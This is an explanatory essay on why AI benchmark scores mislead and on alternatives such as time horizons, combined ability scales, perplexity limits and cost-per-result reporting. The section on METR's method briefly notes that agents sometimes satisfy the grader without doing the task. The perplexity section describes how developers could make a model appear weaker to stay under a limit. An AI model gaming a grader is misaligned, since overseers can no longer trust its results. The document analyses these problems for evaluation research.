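Programming benchmarks are often not a fair sample of programming tasks. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that finds benchmark items relevant to a particular use. Searches for programming in Go returned far fewer items than searches for Python. Suppose a benchmark has 450 Python tasks and 50 Go tasks, and a model solves 80 percent of the Python tasks and 40 percent of the Go tasks. It scores 76 percent. At a company that writes 90 percent of its code in Go and the rest in Python, it would succeed only 44 percent of the time. The company could reweight the results to match its own mix, but with only 50 Go tasks, the margin of error on the Go score is about ±14 percentage points.

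### How often do researchers check?

Psychologists have long had this problem, because they can't observe a personality trait directly and have to infer it from answers to a questionnaire. They developed the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. If a mathematics benchmark has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is good at mathematics, not just at the benchmark's questions.

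Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences:

| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Picks at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
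| Uses error estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the papers gave no evidence of construct validity. Their benchmarks may still be valid, and a paper that does give evidence may be wrong. The counts are somewhat subjective, since pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences, including several that appear in announcements of new models.

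Convenient sources of questions can bias a benchmark in ways that are easy to miss. Many researchers reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME is poor evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

### How the choice of items sets the score

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so early scores were bound to be low. GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1 percent and o1 8 percent, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*.

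A filter like this can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A answers 900 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the organisers keep only the 100 it got wrong. Model B answers 800 of the 1,000 correctly, including 30 of the 100 that remain. On the finished benchmark, B scores 30 percent and A scores zero.

By early 2026, the highest score on Humanity's Last Exam was 38.3 percent, and it has since risen to 54.8 percent. The exam left out questions that existing models could answer, which gave later models an advantage over them. That may explain part of the early rise, but models have clearly improved a great deal too. Mathematics makes up 41 percent of the exam, so the score is little help in choosing a model for customer service.

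Adding easy items has the opposite effect. Suppose a model solves 30 of the 100 hard tasks in a benchmark, and the designers then add 75 easy tasks, all of which it solves:

before: 30 ÷ 100 = 30 percent

after: (30 + 75) ÷ (100 + 75) = 60 percent

The score has doubled, although the model is the same. A better model that solves 40 of the hard tasks and all the easy ones would score 65.7 percent, so its lead over the first model would shrink from 10 points to less than 6.

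Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmark scores have no natural units. A centimetre is the same length everywhere on a ruler, but how much progress a benchmark point represents depends on which tasks the designers chose. If a model solves half of FrontierMath's 300 problems, that doesn't mean AI is halfway to automating mathematics. A sudden gain of 20 percentage points could mean that models have become much better at mathematics, or that they have learned one skill that solves 60 similar problems.

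An uneven mix of difficulty can distort a whole trend. Suppose tasks come in ten levels of difficulty, and models master one more level every year. On a benchmark with ten tasks at each level, the best score rises by 10 points a year. If the benchmark instead has 55 tasks at level six and five at each of the others, the best score rises to 25 percent over five years and then jumps to 80 percent in the sixth. Someone looking at the second benchmark's scores would see years of slow progress and then a breakthrough, although the models improved at the same steady pace.

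Even the ranking of two models can be unclear. Lizka imagines one model that solves 40 percent of FrontierMath's main problems and 20 percent of its hardest set, and another that solves 60 percent and 5 percent. Which is better at mathematics depends on how much the hardest problems should count.

The argument doesn't apply to every benchmark. If researchers draw tasks at random from all the support requests a company received last year, for example, the percentage naturally means the share of those requests the system can handle. Lizka is also more comfortable with measures of real quantities, such as how much faster people work with AI, and thinks ordinary scores can still rank models loosely or show that they have passed a milestone.

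### A percentage for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed an "AGI score" from 0 to 100 percent. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and long-term memory, and each is worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent.

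The ten abilities come from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built on more than a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth. They also described the tasks in general terms instead of fixing a set of questions, so that testers can use the best tests available and companies can't simply train their models on the answers.

They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. The choice matters a lot, as recalculating the total from their scores for each ability shows:

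| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each ability | 27% | 57% |
| 80% for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning | 39% | 79% |
| 80% for the three kinds of memory, vision and speed | 22% | 41% |

(In the last two rows, the favoured abilities share 80 percent of the weight equally, and the others share the remaining 20 percent.) GPT-5 scores well above GPT-4 in every row, but it could be two fifths or four fifths of the way to AGI, depending on the weighting.

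Adding up the points also assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, so by that reasoning its overall score should be far below the 57 percent it received. They warn that a system could score 90 percent and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

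### When the answers leak

A representative set of tasks can still produce a misleading score if a model has seen the answers, which researchers call contamination. The formula for correcting guesses also works here, with the share of memorised answers in place of the chance of a lucky guess. A model that scores 80 percent after memorising 30 percent of the answers can solve about 71 percent of the other items. But outsiders rarely know how much a model has memorised.

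When OpenAI investigated leaks from SWE-bench Verified, it had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, using different approaches to draw out what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one bug description and its fix from the task's identification number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

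Comparing scores on old and new questions gives a better idea of the effect. Bean and colleagues cite research in which models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K. Researchers can also keep some questions secret, or add a unique string of characters to the files so that developers can filter them out of training data. Neither measure fully solves the problem, because even if no answers leak, developers keep the methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and those methods may work less well elsewhere.

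### Medical advice in an exam and in a conversation

Exam questions in medicine list the relevant symptoms, whereas patients have to work out which ones to mention. Getting this information from patients is a large part of a doctor's job. In a classic study cited by *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

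In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being in these situations, decide what to do and name the conditions they had considered.

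They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The models also received the full scenarios directly, with no person in between:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
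| Chose the right response | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People without an assigned chatbot chose the right response about as often as the chatbot users did, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, and many people then left it out of their answer. That is partly understandable, since the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third were right. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

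In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) attributed 12 points of the gap of about 61 points to how patients describe their symptoms, 19 to the back-and-forth of a conversation, and 30 to whether people act on what the model tells them. A benchmark with realistic conversations could capture the first two parts, but researchers have to observe people to measure the third.

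Existing benchmarks would not have predicted these results. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while the people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. Tests in which a language model played the patient didn't predict the results much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and their results on individual scenarios showed no relationship to those of real people.

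The trial took place in 2024, with models that are now far behind the best, and the participants weren't actually ill. Current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the trial, according to company data in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Asking more follow-up questions addresses one of the failures, but measuring how much it helps would require another trial with real users.

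Results with newer systems are mixed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test in which ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within a day or two, instead of going to hospital, in more than half of the emergency cases. But an unrealistic test can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 63.6 percent when they judged urgency in an exam format and 70.1 percent when they answered messages written the way patients write.

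A system designed to interview patients has done well in a real clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, 2026) reports that 100 patients chatted with Google's AMIE before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases. This figure measures the system's list, not what patients would have decided alone. The study had no control group, and all the patients saw a clinician afterwards.

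### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, so it should be closer to actual programming work than a medical exam is to a doctor's work. But it grades fixes with automatic tests instead of the judgement of a project's maintainers, the programmers who look after the code and decide which fixes to accept.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent of them.

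Since even good fixes often failed this review, METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A model whose fixes won approval 34 percent of the time would get an adjusted score of 50 percent. The adjusted scores were still an average of 24 points lower than the scores from the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests.

Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the software or didn't fix the bug at all. A test score can't distinguish these cases, even though a style problem may take minutes to correct and a wrong fix may need to be rewritten from scratch.

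METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have solved many of the style problems, and newer models may do better. METR found weak evidence that scores rose more slowly under human review than on the tests, but that difference largely disappeared when it looked only at the best models of their time.

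The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. METR checked this on fixes for 27 bugs and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit found that overly strict tests were much more common among tasks that models often fail, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

### Do correlated scores solve the problem?

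Defenders of benchmarks can point out that models that do well on one usually do well on others. If so, a score might reflect a general ability that also matters for tasks outside the benchmark, even if the items are a poor sample of the class of tasks.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the correlation. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark often ranked the models as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. A single ability score for each model predicted its answers to both kinds of question about as well as two separate scores did.

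This supports using a benchmark to guess which of two models is better at similar work, but it also means that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the common factor behind benchmark scores seemed largely to reflect model size. Larger models tend to be better at many things, so scores on different benchmarks can rise together even if the benchmarks measure quite different abilities.

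The correlation is much weaker for safety. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often ranked models differently. BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, asks questions such as who is strong if Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might say "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. The format matters too, since benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-text answers tended to rank models similarly even when they covered different subjects.

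Rankings can also change within a single topic. Diddee and colleagues found that the models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could come almost last when they had to complete passages about it. Of the models in the medical trial, Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when working alone and most often in conversation with people, although the differences between models in conversation could be due to chance.

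Even if benchmark scores correlate perfectly with success on real tasks, they don't show how often a model succeeds. If three models score 90, 80 and 70 percent on a benchmark and succeed at 45, 35 and 25 percent of the real tasks, the benchmark ranks them correctly, but the best model's score is twice its real success rate. A company that had measured both percentages for these three models could predict the next model's success rate by subtracting 45 points from its benchmark score. That prediction could be too high if the developer had trained the new model on questions like those in the benchmark, because the training could raise its score without improving its performance on the company's tasks.

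## What can be reported instead of a single percentage?

A company that tests a model on a random sample of its own work gets a percentage it can use directly. Everyone else depends on published results, and a publisher has several ways to make those more informative:

| Measure | What it needs | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill score | The score of a guesser or a constant guess | How much better is this than no skill? | The result depends on which baseline the tester picks |
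| Net benefit | The relative harm of misses and false alarms | Does using the system do more good than harm? | Users may disagree about the harm |
| Time horizon | Human working times for each task | How long a task can the system complete? | Real work is messier than the test tasks |
| Combined ability scale | Many models' scores on overlapping benchmarks | Which model is stronger overall? | One number hides uneven strengths |
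| Cost per accepted result | Prices, checking costs and a good checker | What does a usable answer cost? | Wrong answers that pass the check look cheap |
| Error rate | An answer key with very few mistakes | How often does the system fail? | A handful of items can double or halve it |
| Plain statement | Repeated tests of a described task | What can the system do, and what can't it? | The publisher can choose flattering examples |

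### Measuring tasks by how long people need

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* replaces the percentage with a length of time. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human takes to do a task that the agent would have a 50 percent chance of completing.

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people finish a task in 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates.

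Next, the agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent satisfied the grader without doing the task, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100 percent for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. It can be written as:

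success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an imaginary agent with a horizon of 5 hours and a *b* of 0.6, the curve gives:

| Time a person needs | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

METR also publishes the 80 percent horizon, which here is 30 minutes, a tenth of the headline figure. Real gaps can be this large, as in METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80 percent figure as more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without review, although an agent that fails one task in five still needs a lot of review.

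The imaginary agent's 99 percent horizon would be about 8 seconds. METR doesn't publish that figure for real models, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

A time horizon depends much less than accuracy on the mix of tasks. If a benchmark had 90 five-minute tasks and 10 twenty-hour tasks, the imaginary agent would score about 86 percent. With the numbers swapped, it would score about 36 percent. The fitted curve would be roughly the same in both cases.

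### What a five-hour horizon leaves open

Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours on METR's newer, larger set of tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to a table that Metavert took from METR's data in October 2026. METR last updated its results in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so there was no published horizon for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

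The cause is again saturation. When METR (2026) introduced the larger set in January, it explained that relatively few of the tasks in it were too hard for the newest models. Without enough failures on long tasks, it is unclear whether the curve starts to fall at 20 hours or at 200.

A 50 percent horizon also doesn't show how consistently an agent performs on the same task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

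A time horizon is easy to misread because its unit is human working time. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for five hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do half a day of somebody's job, because METR's testers came to each task without background knowledge. Their times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project, so METR thinks they are probably too long. Leaving out failed attempts may have made the times too short, if the people who gave up would have needed longer.

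METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic grading, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found that horizons in other fields have grown similarly but are very different in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

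Timing people on every task is expensive. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed combining existing scores instead. Their method draws on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

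A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The number *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose three models have each taken one or both of two tests, *a* is 1 for both tests, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50 percent on the easy test, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88 percent on the easy test, so its ability is 2. B also scores 50 percent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 2. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73 percent, so its ability is 1 above that test's difficulty, or 3.

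| | Easy test | Hard test | Average of tests taken | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken (12% predicted) | 50% | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 50% | 69% | 2 |
| Model C | not taken (95% predicted) | 73% | 73% | 3 |

The plain averages make C look only slightly better than B, because C was not given the easy test. The combined scale corrects for this and lets researchers compare A with C, which have no test in common. Real scores never fit the scale perfectly, so a computer finds the values that fit best. This simple formula assumes that scores can run from 0 to 100 percent, so guessing and faulty questions would distort the results.

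Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the method to many benchmarks. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used a version of it to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, combining public benchmarks with Anthropic's own.

The index puts GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, from June, at 162.5. The plausible range for GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.0 to 164.9, includes Fable 5's score, so the index can't show which model is better. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between two models.

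The units have no meaning outside the scale. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty would not change any predictions, so a model at 165 is not 10 percent more capable than one at 150.

But a combined scale can help show whether progress has sped up, which no single saturated benchmark can do. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. That result depends on the curve the index assumes, because a different curve could stretch or squeeze the top of the scale. METR's time horizon is a useful check because it is measured in hours, which don't depend on that curve, and it showed a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI used four measures side by side, including its own index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

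A single ability score can't show that a model is excellent at programming but poor at reading diagrams, so someone who needs a model to read diagrams should look at the separate benchmarks.

### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a yardstick that needs no test questions. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and perplexity measures how well they do it. If *q* is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

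log-perplexity = the average of −ln(q) over all tokens

A model that gave every correct token a 50 percent chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Researchers also call log-perplexity the model's loss, and lower values are better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published perplexity figures for OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

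Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence. He proposed that AI developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea, calling perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respected it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

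Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's reply also warned that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

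OpenAI's models support Kaplan's point about what loss doesn't measure. According to Lorica, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also look similar on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. Someone who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the progress between them.

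*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises a different objection, that companies could game the measure by making a model look weaker than it is to stay within a limit. For example, a very capable model might never produce the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

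Even companies acting in good faith may get figures that can't be compared. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference.

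Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as part of a wider set of limits, because it would slow development and companies could amend it later. Perplexity is of little use for judging whether AI has solved a class of tasks. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

### Errors, costs and plain statements

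Evaluators can report the error rate instead of accuracy, which makes it easier to see how much a small gain near the top can matter. An improvement from 98 to 99 percent accuracy halves the errors, while one from 50 to 51 percent removes only one error in 50.

The ceiling has a large effect on this calculation. The newsletter Understanding AI gives MMLU scores of 88.7 percent for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025, a 13 percent reduction in errors. But about 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain mistakes. If a flawless system would score 93.5 percent, the gap to that ceiling shrank by 31 percent, from 4.8 points to 3.3.

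Error rates from a small test can look more precise than they are. On 500 questions, scores of 98 and 99 percent mean 10 errors and 5 errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

For a buyer, the cost of a usable answer may matter more than either percentage:

cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts accepted

Suppose one model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time, while another costs $10 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If checking is free, an accepted result costs $5 with the first model and about $17 with the second. If an expert charges $30 to check each attempt, those costs rise to $80 and about $67, so the second model becomes the cheaper one to use.

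An average cost can hide how expensive the last few successes were. In First Proof's October round, ProofCouncil's 9 solutions cost an average of about $210 each, but the two additional solutions beyond GPT-6 Astra's 7 cost about $926 each. The formula also counts every accepted answer as correct, so if the checker accepts wrong answers, the buyer has to add the damage they cause to the total cost.

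Sometimes a written description is more useful than any number because it can give the task, the conditions and the point where agents start to fail. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, asks agents to rebuild existing programs from their documentation. Agents can run the original program but can't see its code. On Epoch AI's podcast, its developer Tom Adamczewski said agents could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. With budgets of up to about a billion tokens, they had not yet finished the hardest programs, of around 100,000 lines.

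Such statements go out of date quickly, and a single striking example proves little. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave leading models the manual for a piece of IKEA furniture and photographs of its parts, and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models were right about 40 percent of the time. Epoch AI's staff came up with the test at a team retreat, so it is good evidence that the models had a weakness at the time, but it doesn't measure how well models see in general.

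### The case for a single score

People keep asking for one number despite these alternatives. Adamczewski argued on the podcast that benchmarks will survive because people want to know quickly which of two new models is better. A single score is easy to calculate once the benchmark exists, anyone can compare it with last year's, and it usually ranks models in roughly the right order.

The host asked whether benchmarks are doomed, since most now saturate within months and new ones can cost millions of dollars. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, called the present almost a "golden age of benchmarking". He accepted that benchmarks may cover a shrinking share of the questions people have about AI, but thought the total amount people learn from them is growing because models can do so much more. He thinks even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful,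 because it turns a vague impression of progress into a measurement. GPQA took about two years to saturate, which he credits to the effort its makers put into checking the questions.

Burnham and Adamczewski build benchmarks for a living, so their optimism isn't surprising, but their argument is sound for comparing models. Whether a single score is enough to decide how to use a model is a separate question. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could lead a user to a wrong decision. All 26 carried a significant risk of at least one kind. They note that many benchmarks were never meant to guide such decisions and can still be excellent research tools.

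A long list of numbers also makes selective quoting easier. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good one on 20 independent tests. On each test, the company's model has a 2.5 percent chance of a lead that looks statistically significant. The chance of at least one such lead is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40 percent, and the company can quote that lead in its announcement.

Companies can also present a single score misleadingly. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases in which companies tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models' scores with outdated scores for competitors' models. If a company tests 10 variants on 500 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 80 percent and makes errors independently, the highest score will be almost 3 points too high on average.

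The best protection in both cases is to decide what to publish before seeing the results. Under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers should report the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty and a sample question with the model's response. They should also state which results would count against their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. A company that follows the standard can still put one score at the top.

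### One result, reported twice

Suppose a group of hospitals tests an AI system that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. The short report is: "The system scored 93 percent." A fuller report could look like this:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Test | 1,000 past prescriptions, of which 100 contain a dangerous combination |
| Accuracy | 93%, averaged over five runs |
| No-skill score | 90%, from calling every prescription safe (skill score: 30%) |
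| Detections | 80 of the 100 dangerous prescriptions, with a margin of about ±8 |
| False alarms | 50 of the 900 safe prescriptions |
| Base rate | 10% in the test, 1% in the hospitals |
| Human baseline | 20 hospital pharmacists, two minutes per prescription: 95% accuracy, 70 detections, 20 false alarms |
| Ceiling | About 99%, since reviewers found 2 mistakes in a random 200 of the test's answers |
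| Repeat runs | The system flagged 72 of the dangerous prescriptions in all five runs and 12 in none |
| Error costs | The hospitals consider a miss as bad as 50 false alarms |

The pharmacists are more accurate than the system, but they miss more dangerous prescriptions. To see which matters more, the hospitals can apply both sets of error rates to 10,000 of their own prescriptions, of which about 100 would be dangerous:

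| | Missed | False alarms | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything safe | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Pharmacists | 30 | 220 | 1,720 |
| AI system | 20 | 550 | 1,550 |

The system does slightly less harm than the pharmacists, although only about one in eight of its warnings would be correct. It catches 10 more dangerous prescriptions than they do but raises 330 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing one dangerous prescription is worse than raising 33 false alarms.

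The system's lead is also uncertain. If it catches only 72 percent of dangerous prescriptions, which is within the margin of error, its total harm rises to 1,950 and the pharmacists do better. The hospitals should test it on several hundred more dangerous prescriptions before they rely on it. They should also check whether pharmacists catch the 12 that the system never flagged. If so, using both might be safer than using either alone.
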